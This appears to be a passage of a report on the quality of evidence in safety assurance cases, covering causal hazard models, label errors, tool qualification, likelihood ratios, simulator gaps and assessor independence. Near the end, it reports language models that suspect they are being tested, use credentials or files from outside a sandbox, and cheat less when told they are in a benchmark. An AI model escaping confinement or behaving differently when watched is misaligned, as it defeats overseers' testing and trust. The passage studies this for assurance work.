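Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that people can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine. Their guidance also covers only activities before deployment. A claim covering twelve months also needs evidence about maintenance and daily operation, which the developer has to get elsewhere.

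### Arguing from causes

The causal models that Burton and colleagues recommend for checking safety requirements represent cause and effect. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why a model that only predicts is not enough. Suppose records show fewer crashes in fog because drivers slow down. A model trained on those records might rate fog as safe. The assessor needs to know what would happen if the fog thickened and the car did not slow down, and cannot infer that from the correlation.

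A small causal model can help engineers find causes of a collision that they haven't dealt with. A car hits a stationary object if its stopping distance is longer than the distance at which it detects the object. Fog, glare and a dirty lens reduce the detection distance, while speed, a wet road and worn brakes increase the stopping distance. Engineers can check that a requirement or a limit in the operational design domain (ODD) deals with each of these six causes. If they have set a speed limit that is safe only on dry roads, the check will show that they still need a requirement or limit for wet roads.

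*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models of this kind that a computer can check, and illustrates them with hazard analysis for automated driving. The approach improves on a bare list because reviewers can see and challenge the reason for each item. But it establishes completeness only relative to the model. If the model omits roadworks as a cause of missing lane markings, checking it won't reveal that the car needs a requirement for roadworks.

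### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026 had a different cause, since the company knew about the hazard. When it began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

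In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV said the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the earlier ones.

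Waymo had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but this is weak evidence of how safely its cars handle closures. The company said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incidents, so its injury figures would not include them. Even a very high crash rate in closures would hardly change the average. For example, a hypothetical fleet with 82 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers on 999 miles out of every 1,000, but 20 times as many on the remaining mile, which runs through roadworks, would still have 80 per cent fewer crashes overall. To judge whether the evidence is complete, an assessor has to break the record down by condition and include near misses as well as crashes.

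Excluding roadworks from the ODD would not have solved the problem, because a car has to recognise a closure to stay out of it, and Waymo's cars had failed to do that. The DMV's freeway ban covers far more road than the closures do, but a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. City streets have roadworks too, so Waymo still needs separate evidence that its cars can handle roadworks there.

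### Is completeness possible in an open world?

On an open street, there may always be doubts nobody knows about. This objection to indefeasibility applies to completeness too, and Burton and colleagues agree that some uncertainty is inevitable. But many gaps involve ordinary situations. Roadworks are one example. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Any driver could have listed these situations, so an assessor can ask for evidence about each of them without knowing everything that might happen on a road.

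Developers can deal with situations that nobody can list by limiting the claim and recording the remaining gaps as assurance deficits. A useful record includes what is unknown, which claim this weakens, what restriction applies in the meantime and who will resolve it. For the office robot it might read: "We have not tested the robot in half-lit corridors, so we do not know whether it stops for people there. Until the safety engineer completes those trials in March, the robot will not run after the cleaners dim the lights at six." The manager still has to decide whether she can accept the gap, and a developer who wants approval may be tempted to leave out the worst deficits.

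Developers then have to keep watching the system in use, partly to find types of encounter missing from their list. If the robot's log grows from 2,000 encounters to 20,000 and the number of types seen exactly once rises only from 30 to 40, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type falls from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent. A later increase in this estimate would suggest that the building or its use had changed.

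Monitoring finds a gap only after the system has encountered it, and the people nearby bear the risk. This may be acceptable for a robot that moves at walking pace and stops whenever it is unsure. Stopping a car at freeway speed may itself be dangerous, so the developer needs evidence before deployment that the car will recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond safely.

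## When is the evidence correct?

Developers learn how a system copes with a strange situation from records, and the records may be wrong. Evidence is correct when its data, measurements and analyses are accurate, whether or not the system works. If the office robot hits a dummy in 40 of 100 trials, an accurate report of those trials is correct evidence that the robot performs badly. A report that the same robot stopped in time in all 100 trials is incorrect evidence if the timer ran slow and made late stops look fast enough.

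### From the corridor to the report

In one trial, a tester steps round a blind corner as the robot approaches. According to the report, the robot "detected the person and stopped in time". An error can occur at any of the six steps between the event and that statement.

| Step | An error that can enter | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | the camera's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the wheel sensor's, so the robot seems to react sooner than it did | send both devices one signal and compare the times they record |
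| Labelling | the labeller marks the frame where the whole person is visible, not the first frame that shows a foot | a second person labels the frames without seeing the first labels |
| Pass criterion | any stop counts as a pass, even one after contact | apply the criterion to a staged collision |
| Tool | the scoring program skips damaged files, including those that a collision cut short | compare the number of trials scored with the number run |
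| Analysis | the analyst enters feet in a column of metres | a second analyst recalculates from the raw files |
| Report | the author credits the result to a newer version of the software | trace the result back to the recording and the version that ran |

None of these errors changes how the robot behaves. Developers usually find the errors that make a good robot fail, because they investigate the failure, but errors that let a bad robot pass are less likely to be found because few people investigate a pass.

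A pass criterion can reject correct work or accept faulty work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks marked by automatic tests, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject programs that work, while others check too little and accept unfinished ones. For 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, the fault that human engineers reported most often was overly lenient tests, more than twice the share that OpenAI's AI-assisted review found.

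Such faults are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI. The share was 13.2 per cent in mathematics and 42.2 per cent in safety and alignment. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, which means the original errors had made the models look worse than they were.

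### When the labels are wrong

To test whether the robot's camera software can tell frames with a person from frames without one, engineers compare its answers with labels that people have supplied. Let the software be wrong on 1 per cent of frames and the labels on 3 per cent. The test records an error whenever the two disagree. If their mistakes are independent, that happens in two ways:

software wrong, label right: 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097

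software right, label wrong: 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297

The measured error is the sum, 0.0394, or about 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the true figure. (In another 0.03 per cent of frames both are wrong. With only two possible answers they then agree, and the test counts a success.)

An engineer who knows how often the labels are wrong can work backwards:

true error = (measured error − label error) / (1 − 2 × label error)

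This gives 0.0094 / 0.94, or 1 per cent. But the result is sensitive to the assumed label error rate. If the engineer thought that 2 per cent of the labels were wrong instead of 3, the same measurement would give an estimate of 2 per cent, twice the true error.

The mistakes are not independent if the software has learned from the same labellers. They may tend to overlook people half hidden by a door frame, in the training frames as well as the test frames. If *b* is the share of frames on which the software and the label are both wrong, then:

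measured error = true error + label error − 2*b*

A worse program might repeat all the labellers' mistakes and make its own on another 1 per cent of frames. Its true error would be 4 per cent, but its measured error would be 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 per cent, well below the 3.9 per cent measured for the better program.

A similar reversal appears in Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, who relabelled KITTI, a set of street scenes used to test driving software. Marking every visible object raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels but 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. (The score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its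 detections are right.)

Part of that drop comes from a labelling convention rather than mistakes. KITTI's original labels leave out objects in "don't care" regions, and the new labels include them. In the broad count, the missing objects equal 57.4 per cent of the number originally labelled. The figure is 2.4 per cent if we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and that the labellers could identify with confidence.

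Testers often look for bad labels by reviewing apparent failures, and this finds many of the bad labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. About 11.1 per cent of the labels were wrong, but this rose to 61 per cent among images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label.

However, reviewing only the recorded failures misses any failures wrongly recorded as successes. Every failure recorded for the worse program above is genuine, so the review would leave its misleading failure rate of 1 per cent unchanged. The tester should also relabel a random sample of the successes. About 3 per cent of these are wrong, so a sample of 100 has roughly a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

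People who relabel data should not see the existing label. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a label for kitchen objects raised that label's share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points, but had little or no such effect in KITTI. Developers also need to tell labellers about their mistakes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) describes labelling processes without a feedback loop, in which the same errors persist from round to round.

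### Tools, origins and versions

In aviation, engineers use *tool qualification* to show that they can rely on a software tool for a particular job. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Engineers don't usually qualify a compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, because they test that program.

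The strictest level, TQL-1, has 76 objectives and applies, for example, to a tool that writes code for the most critical software when nobody reviews that code. Most tools are at the lightest level, TQL-5, which covers tools that can miss an error in the product but cannot introduce one. This level has 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how the makers developed the tool.

By that logic, the logging program that recorded "stopped in time" after a collision would need only light scrutiny, since it cannot make the robot hit anyone. Light scrutiny is reasonable when other checks could catch what the tool misses. But test scores may be most of the evidence for a learned system, so the program that produces them deserves closer scrutiny.

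*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a tool that was supposed to alter the format of test questions. The alterations almost always worked when checked against an old version of the formatting code, but they had no effect on two multiple-choice benchmarks in the code that actually built the questions. A model would have seemed perfectly robust to format changes on those benchmarks because its questions never changed. Comparing the original and altered questions as the model receives them would expose the fault.

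Developers can now use AI to draft the evidence. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL have no formal criteria yet for accepting certification evidence generated by machine learning. It calls for experts to review all such material, because a language model can produce plausible but false entries.

*Data provenance* is the history of a dataset, including where it came from and what people did to it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a "data card" that states the data's source, date and original purpose, every transformation, any synthetic material and known limitations. The Department also wants testers to check for poisoning, or deliberate tampering with data.

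Provenance also shows whether two sources are independent. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), later benchmarks often copy labels from earlier ones, including the errors. If a system does well on a benchmark and on another that copied its labels, the second result may add little evidence.

A *configuration record* identifies the versions of the system, data, labels, tools and settings that produced a result. Without one, nobody can tell whether a good score came from the software now in the robot or from an earlier version. Kapusta and colleagues also include procedures for use after deployment, to verify that every deployed system runs the correct configuration.

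These records also let others repeat the test. *Repeatability* means getting the same result again under the same conditions. Repeating a test exposes one-off mistakes and random variation, but not a constant error, such as one caused by a slow timer. The tester needs a different timer to find that error.

### What a formal proof leaves out

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. Tests can only sample those cases. But the proof does not establish that the model matches the machine or that the specification requires the right behavior.

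Let the office robot travel at 1.5 metres a second, react in 0.2 seconds and slow down by 1.5 metres a second every second. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres

If the sensor detects every obstacle at 1.2 metres, the robot always stops at least 15 centimetres short of a stationary one. The mathematics is valid, but the model assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance becomes 1.8 metres and the robot hits the obstacle.

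The *specification* is also too narrow, because it mentions only stationary obstacles. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it would cover about 1.7 metres in that time. Even a useless robot can satisfy a specification. "Whenever the sensor reports a person, the robot brakes within 0.2 seconds" is true of a robot whose sensor never reports anyone.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore require a separate claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Meeting the requirements shows that the system is safe only if this claim is true.

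*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) offers a useful way to record what a guarantee depends on, by separating mathematical proofs, conditions supported by data, decisions by someone with authority, and engineering assumptions. The robot's stopping formula has a proof, while its deceleration comes from measurements. The building manager decides whether 15 centimetres is enough, and the engineers assume that any software they used to check the proof works. Tests of that software support the assumption but don't prove it.

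### Who checks the checks?

Every check in this chain is evidence about other evidence, and could also be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". Engineers have to stop checking at some point, whichever theory of where justification ends is correct.

The doubt usually shrinks quickly with each check, because a faulty check matters only if there was an error for it to catch. For example, if a timer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and calibration would miss the fault 5 per cent of the time, the chance of an undetected fault is 0.25 per cent. A few such checks can make the remaining doubt too small to affect the decision.

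Agreement between checks supports the evidence only if the checks do not share a flaw. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors shared by the process that generates a benchmark's reference answers and the process that replays them. When both apply the same mistaken rule, they agree even though the answer is wrong, so a useful check has to derive the answer in a different way.

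Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when the same grounds for trusting evidence apply across a case, developers can argue for them once, in a separate claim. They could support that claim with good process, competent people, configuration management tools and adequate security. This saves repetition, but a weakness in the shared process affects every item of evidence that relies on it.

Aviation has a more explicit rule for when to stop qualifying tools. Under the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a tool used to build or check a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool needs qualification if it replaces required work and nobody verifies its output. It needs the same level as the tool it helps to build if it could introduce an error, and TQL-5 if it could only miss one. Tools used to build or check a TQL-5 tool need no qualification.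 The rule is a convention that aviation can defend with long experience of software tools, but newer fields have less experience to draw on.

Checking labels may end in disagreement. A second relabelling of ImageNet found that 15.7 per cent of the original labels were wrong, compared with 11.1 per cent in the first, and Guo finds that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of images. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that even their improved KITTI labels still miss 11.6 per cent of visible objects. When labels conflict, a tester should report the range of results under the competing sets rather than treat one set as the truth.

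The assessor who wondered whether her checks could end at the robot's timer has an easier problem, because she can film some of the stops and count the frames. If the film and the timer never differ by more than 0.02 seconds, the robot travels at most 3 centimetres in that time. The margin is 15 centimetres, so for that claim her checks can end at the timer.

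## When is the evidence relevant?

An accurate timer shows how quickly the robot stopped in its trials, but the manager wants to know how it will behave in her corridors next year. Evidence is relevant to a claim only when we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. Accurate trial records therefore don't help her if a dangerous robot would have produced the same ones.

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. For evidence *e* and claim *c*:

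likelihood ratio = P(*e* | *c*) / P(*e* | not *c*)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the test by this ratio gives its odds after the test.

Suppose 99 per cent of safe robots pass an easy test, and so do 90 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. If a manager is 50 per cent confident that a robot is safe, a pass raises her confidence to about 52 per cent. Now suppose 99 per cent of safe robots pass a harder test, but only 10 per cent of unsafe ones do. The ratio is 9.9, and a pass raises her confidence from 50 to about 91 per cent.

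If the passes are independent, 24 passes of the easy test are worth about one pass of the hard one (1.1²⁴ is about 9.9). But an unsafe robot that passes because the test never includes a wet floor will pass all 24. The manager would learn much more from a failure on the easy test than from a pass, because an unsafe robot is ten times as likely as a safe one to fail it.

### How much did the test add?

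An assessor can be very confident after a test without the test having done much. If she was already 95 per cent sure of the robot, a pass on the easy test takes her to 95.4. To separate what the evidence adds from what she believed anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to *confirmation measures*, which philosophers and statisticians devised to express how strongly evidence supports a claim. Here are four of them, applied to the two tests (with logarithms to base 10):

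| Measure | What it compares | Easy test, starting at 50% | Hard test, starting at 50% | Hard test, starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | confidence after and before, as the logarithm of a ratio | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Eells | confidence after and before, as a difference | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Good | the two likelihoods, as the logarithm of their ratio | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | the two likelihoods, as their difference divided by their sum | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

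All four measures score the hard test higher than the easy one when the assessor starts with 50 per cent confidence. When she starts at 95 per cent, the hard test scores only 0.02 on Keynes's measure, the same as the easy test scored from 50 per cent, because her confidence has little room to rise. The measures of Good and of Kemeny and Oppenheim depend only on the likelihoods, so they are better for judging relevance. Both are zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

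Bloomfield and Rushby think "low", "medium" and "high" will often do instead of numbers, since the main benefit comes from having to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. People building a case for a system seldom ask that unprompted.

Evidence that seems to support a claim can count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example from Good about the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no white ones and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false.

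The same reasoning helps a developer choose what to do next. After a thousand good stops, everyone expects another, so one more can hardly raise anyone's confidence. An analysis of the program's code could raise it much more. Suppose the assessor is 55 per cent sure that the robot is safe and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the analysis will find no fault. If a safe robot would certainly get a clean result, that result raises her confidence to 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92 per cent.

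### A good record on another rocket

The rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), reports that both inertial reference systems, which work out the rocket's position and movement, failed together at 36 seconds.

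Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had a good record. One routine, which Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the margin seemed large enough on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The backup unit had just failed in the same way because it ran the same program.

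There is no reason to doubt the records of Ariane 4's flights, but software that was bound to fail on Ariane 5 would have worked just as well on Ariane 4. As evidence that the software would work on Ariane 5, those flights therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A test of the inertial system on Ariane 5's own trajectory would have had a very high ratio, but nobody ran one before the launch.

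Developers who rely on *service history*, the record of a system already in use, should therefore ask how much of it comes from the conditions that matter. Suppose the office robot has run for 5,000 hours in a bank without hitting anyone, but only 1 per cent of those hours were in dim light. For a building with dim corridors, the relevant history is 50 hours. By the rule for failure-free tests, 50 hours without a collision rules out only rates worse than about one collision per 17 hours in dim light.

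Developers sometimes change a system on purpose between testing and use. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of companies that test automated driving, describes engineers shrinking their models for deployment and then repeating the simulations. Repeating them is necessary because the smaller model may make different mistakes.

Evidence about another version of a system can still be useful if the assessor knows which version has more of the property being assessed. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. METR thought it unlikely that the early version could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, which supports the same conclusion about the released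 model. This finding would not support a claim that the released model is honest, because knowing which version is better at research doesn't help the assessor work out which one lies more.

### A new room and a simulated one

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) put a small self-driving car on indoor tracks with obstacles and built a simulated copy of the car and the rooms. They tried two driving programs. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of the first room, that steered directly from camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path round them.

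Whether a new environment makes old evidence irrelevant depends on what the system responds to. In the first room, the camera network completed all ten of its real runs. In a second room, with another floor colour, narrower lane markings and a busier background, it left the track in all three runs, after covering about 37 per cent of the course. The depth-sensor program completed all three of its runs in the second room, presumably because floor colour has little effect on a depth sensor.

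The simulator gave no warning, since the camera network completed all three runs in the simulated second room. On the harder of the two layouts in the first room, the simulator was wrong about both programs:

| How the test ran | Failures of the camera network | Failures of the depth-sensor program |
|---|---|---|
| real car, real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| everything simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
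| real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| real car, real sensor data with simulated obstacles added | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

An engineer who trusted the simulator would have rejected the program that worked and approved the one that failed half the time. The samples are small, however. If simulation and reality were equally hard for the depth-sensor program, all four of its failures would still occur in only one of the two about 8 per cent of the time by chance. For the camera network's five failures, that probability is under 1 per cent.

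A further experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the depth-sensor program's results. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation. The fault was in how the program perceived obstacles, and the simulator had hidden this by supplying sensor data that were too clean. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a radius of about 1 metre compared with the real car's 1.8. Using the real car removed that error, but the camera network still failed every run with simulated images. Tests of a toy car among stationary obstacles can't show how often simulators mislead the makers of full-size vehicles, but they do show that the same simulator can make one program look better than it is and another look worse.

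*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors "false confidence" and "false alarms". It reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 of which reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. It warns that making one part of a simulation more realistic doesn't show that simulated and physical tests produce the same verdicts. The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* likewise judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator adequate for testing how a car plans its path may be useless for testing what its cameras see, which fits the small car's results.

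The direct way to validate a simulator is to run the same scenarios in simulation and with a real car, then compare the results. Suppose the real car passes 40 of 50 scenarios and fails 10, and the simulator passes 38 of the 40 and 2 of the 10. A simulated pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. But the 20 per cent is based on only ten real failures, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, and the ratio could be as low as 1.7. To narrow that interval, the developer needs more scenarios that the real car fails, which people are reluctant to stage.

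### Measuring something else

Evidence from the right version in the right place can still concern the wrong quantity. Suppose the robot's camera takes 20 pictures a second, and its software finds the person in 99 per cent of them. If the misses are scattered, each one lasts a twentieth of a second and hardly matters. If they come in runs of 20, the robot misses the person for a full second and travels 1.5 metres in that time, which is farther than its sensor can see. The score is 99 per cent in both cases, so the manager cannot use it to work out which robot she has.

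Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating two claims in such cases, one about what people measured and one about what they want to know, with an argument connecting them. Their example comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures measured damage, but the Air Force wanted to know where armour would help aircraft survive. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that most aircraft hit in the engines had been lost and so were missing from the count. The engines therefore needed the armour, even though the fuselage had more holes.

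A count of the robot's near misses has a similar weakness if staff report only those in which they saw it coming.

### When evidence expires

Evidence that was relevant on the day of approval can stop being relevant although nobody has altered a word of it. This happens when the system, its surroundings or its use changes, and a developer can list in advance the events that should prompt a reassessment:

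| What changes | Events that should trigger reassessment of the office robot | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| the system | a software update, a new sensor, wheels worn past a limit | trials of every function the change could affect |
| the surroundings | new flooring, a glass partition, a dimmer lighting schedule | trials in the altered corridors |
| the use | heavier parcels, a night shift, visitors who do not know the robot | the hazard analysis, then trials of any new hazard |
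| what people know | a collision, an unexplained stop, an accident with a similar robot elsewhere | whichever part of the argument the event casts doubt on |

The last row matters because an assessor may have to reassess a system that has not changed. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of its models' alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

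Some systems change without any event to list in the table. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* discusses AI agents that remember earlier sessions. Such an agent is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if nobody has issued an update. The paper therefore proposes that some evidence should have expiry conditions, that a named owner should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty, and that the decision to field the system should be ongoing. A fixed expiry date is crude because evidence doesn't suddenly lose its relevance on that date, but it catches slow changes that no single event would reveal.

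Anthropic presents the alignment argument for each new model as a list of differences from the argument for the last. Mowshowitz thinks this is more or less unavoidable when releases are so frequent, but fears that people will dismiss each small change and keep believing the argument after they should have stopped. Even if each of ten updates has an independent 95 per cent chance of leaving the argument sound, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that it will still be sound after all ten. Someone should therefore rebuild the argument from the beginning every so often.

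### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the office robot, some language models can at least guess whether they are in a trial or in ordinary use. This weakens the evidence from a trial even when the version, the task and the measure are all correct.

Consider the hard test again, which only 10 per cent of unsafe systems pass. Suppose an unsafe system passes whenever it recognises the test, and otherwise has its usual 10 per cent chance:

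| Chance that an unsafe system recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 19% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1 |

At 90 per cent, the hard test has become as weak as the easy one.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show why this is now a practical problem. The company ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But suspicion of being under evaluation also appeared in its output more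 often than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The low figure could mean that the model has become better behaved, or that it has become better at spotting tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes results from a separate set of automated audits in which Anthropic examined models' internal activity. Awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for the company's Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost equally aware, yet Opus 5.5 reached outside the sandbox in 3.3 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although a model may be more suspicious in the audits than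 in the sandbox tests, or the reverse.

cheema objects that Anthropic measured how often awareness occurs but gave little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour, in size or even direction. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real.

A tester can measure the effect by changing only what the model has reason to believe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), also on LessWrong, peralice used a task that tempts models to cheat and compared runs with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. One of the models was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34 per cent of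 runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was artificial. The line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case the model was following the hint rather than hiding its tendency to cheat. Either way, an assessor who saw only the labelled benchmark would have underestimated the cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of nearly five.

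Test awareness does not weaken the evidence if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. A developer could claim this in the assurance case and support it with paired trials like these across many ordinary tasks. Records of real work are the other obvious source of evidence, and Anthropic reviews transcripts from inside the company. Those transcripts are relevant to how the model behaves for Anthropic's staff, who may ask for different things than customers do.

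## When is the evidence objective?

A company that reviews its own transcripts has a stake in what it finds, and the test of objectivity is whether competent people with no such stake would read them the same way. Haugen takes his account of objectivity from the philosopher Heather Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In this account, objectivity has three dimensions: how people produce evidence, how they reason about it, and how a group checks both. The dimensions overlap and each is a matter of degree, so Haugen would not add up scores. He leaves the overall judgement to experts.

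### Three dimensions of one test campaign

Suppose the office robot's developer runs 200 trials at a blind corner, and the claim allows late stops in at most 2 per cent of them. The robot stops late 6 times, or 3 per cent.

How objectively evidence is *produced* depends on the method and on how people apply it. A tester who hopes for a pass may press a stopwatch slightly early without noticing, whereas a light beam across the corridor gives the same reading whoever is on duty. The tester may also step out when the robot looks ready, so the timing should be random.

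The next danger is in the *reasoning*. The analyst sees that a floor mat had slipped in five of the six late stops, calls these trials set-up errors and removes them. That leaves one late stop in 195, about 0.5 per cent, and the robot passes. But she looked at the mat only when the robot was late. A colleague watches all 200 recordings and finds that the mat had slipped in 50 of them:

| Trials | Late stops | Rate |
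|---|---|---|
| 50 with a slipped mat | 5 | 10% |
| 150 with the mat in place | 1 | 0.7% |

The analyst had deleted the campaign's most useful result, that the robot often stops late on a slipped mat. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence people demand, but not to replace evidence. Under that rule, an analyst may ask for another thousand trials out of worry for pedestrians, but may not drop five trials to get the robot approved.

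The colleague's review belongs to the *social* dimension. Haugen considers such checks stronger when the group's members have different but relevant expertise. Three engineers who built the robot together may all assume that mats don't matter. A statistician would ask why every excluded trial was a failure, and a cleaner would know how often the mats slip.

### Independence is only part of it

Haugen treats independence from the developer as part of the reasoning dimension, so an independent person can still lack objectivity. An outside consultant may want another contract, or may work for a rival and hope the robot fails. And the developer's own engineer can produce sound evidence with the light beam if she keeps every recording and anyone can repeat the trials.

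IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard, distinguishes three forms of independence, and each protects against a different kind of pressure.

| Form | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | the checkers did not develop the system, and form their own understanding of the problem | they repeat the developers' assumption about mats |
| Managerial | the checkers choose what to examine and how, and report without the developers' permission | the project manager tells them to skip the blind corner |
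| Financial | the developers do not control the checkers' budget | the money runs out just after the first late stop |

The standard associates its highest integrity level with all three.

The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), a British standard for assurance work other than financial audits, requires at least three parties. The *responsible party* answers for what is being examined, the *practitioner* examines it, and the *intended users* rely on the practitioner's report. For the robot, these are the developer, the assessor and the building manager. If the developer hires the assessor, she depends for her fee on the company she is judging.

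The rules on auditors' independence cover fees, gifts, investments, family ties, recent jobs with the client and long association with it. The standard separately requires scepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. An assessor can meet all the independence rules and still accept the developer's claims uncritically.

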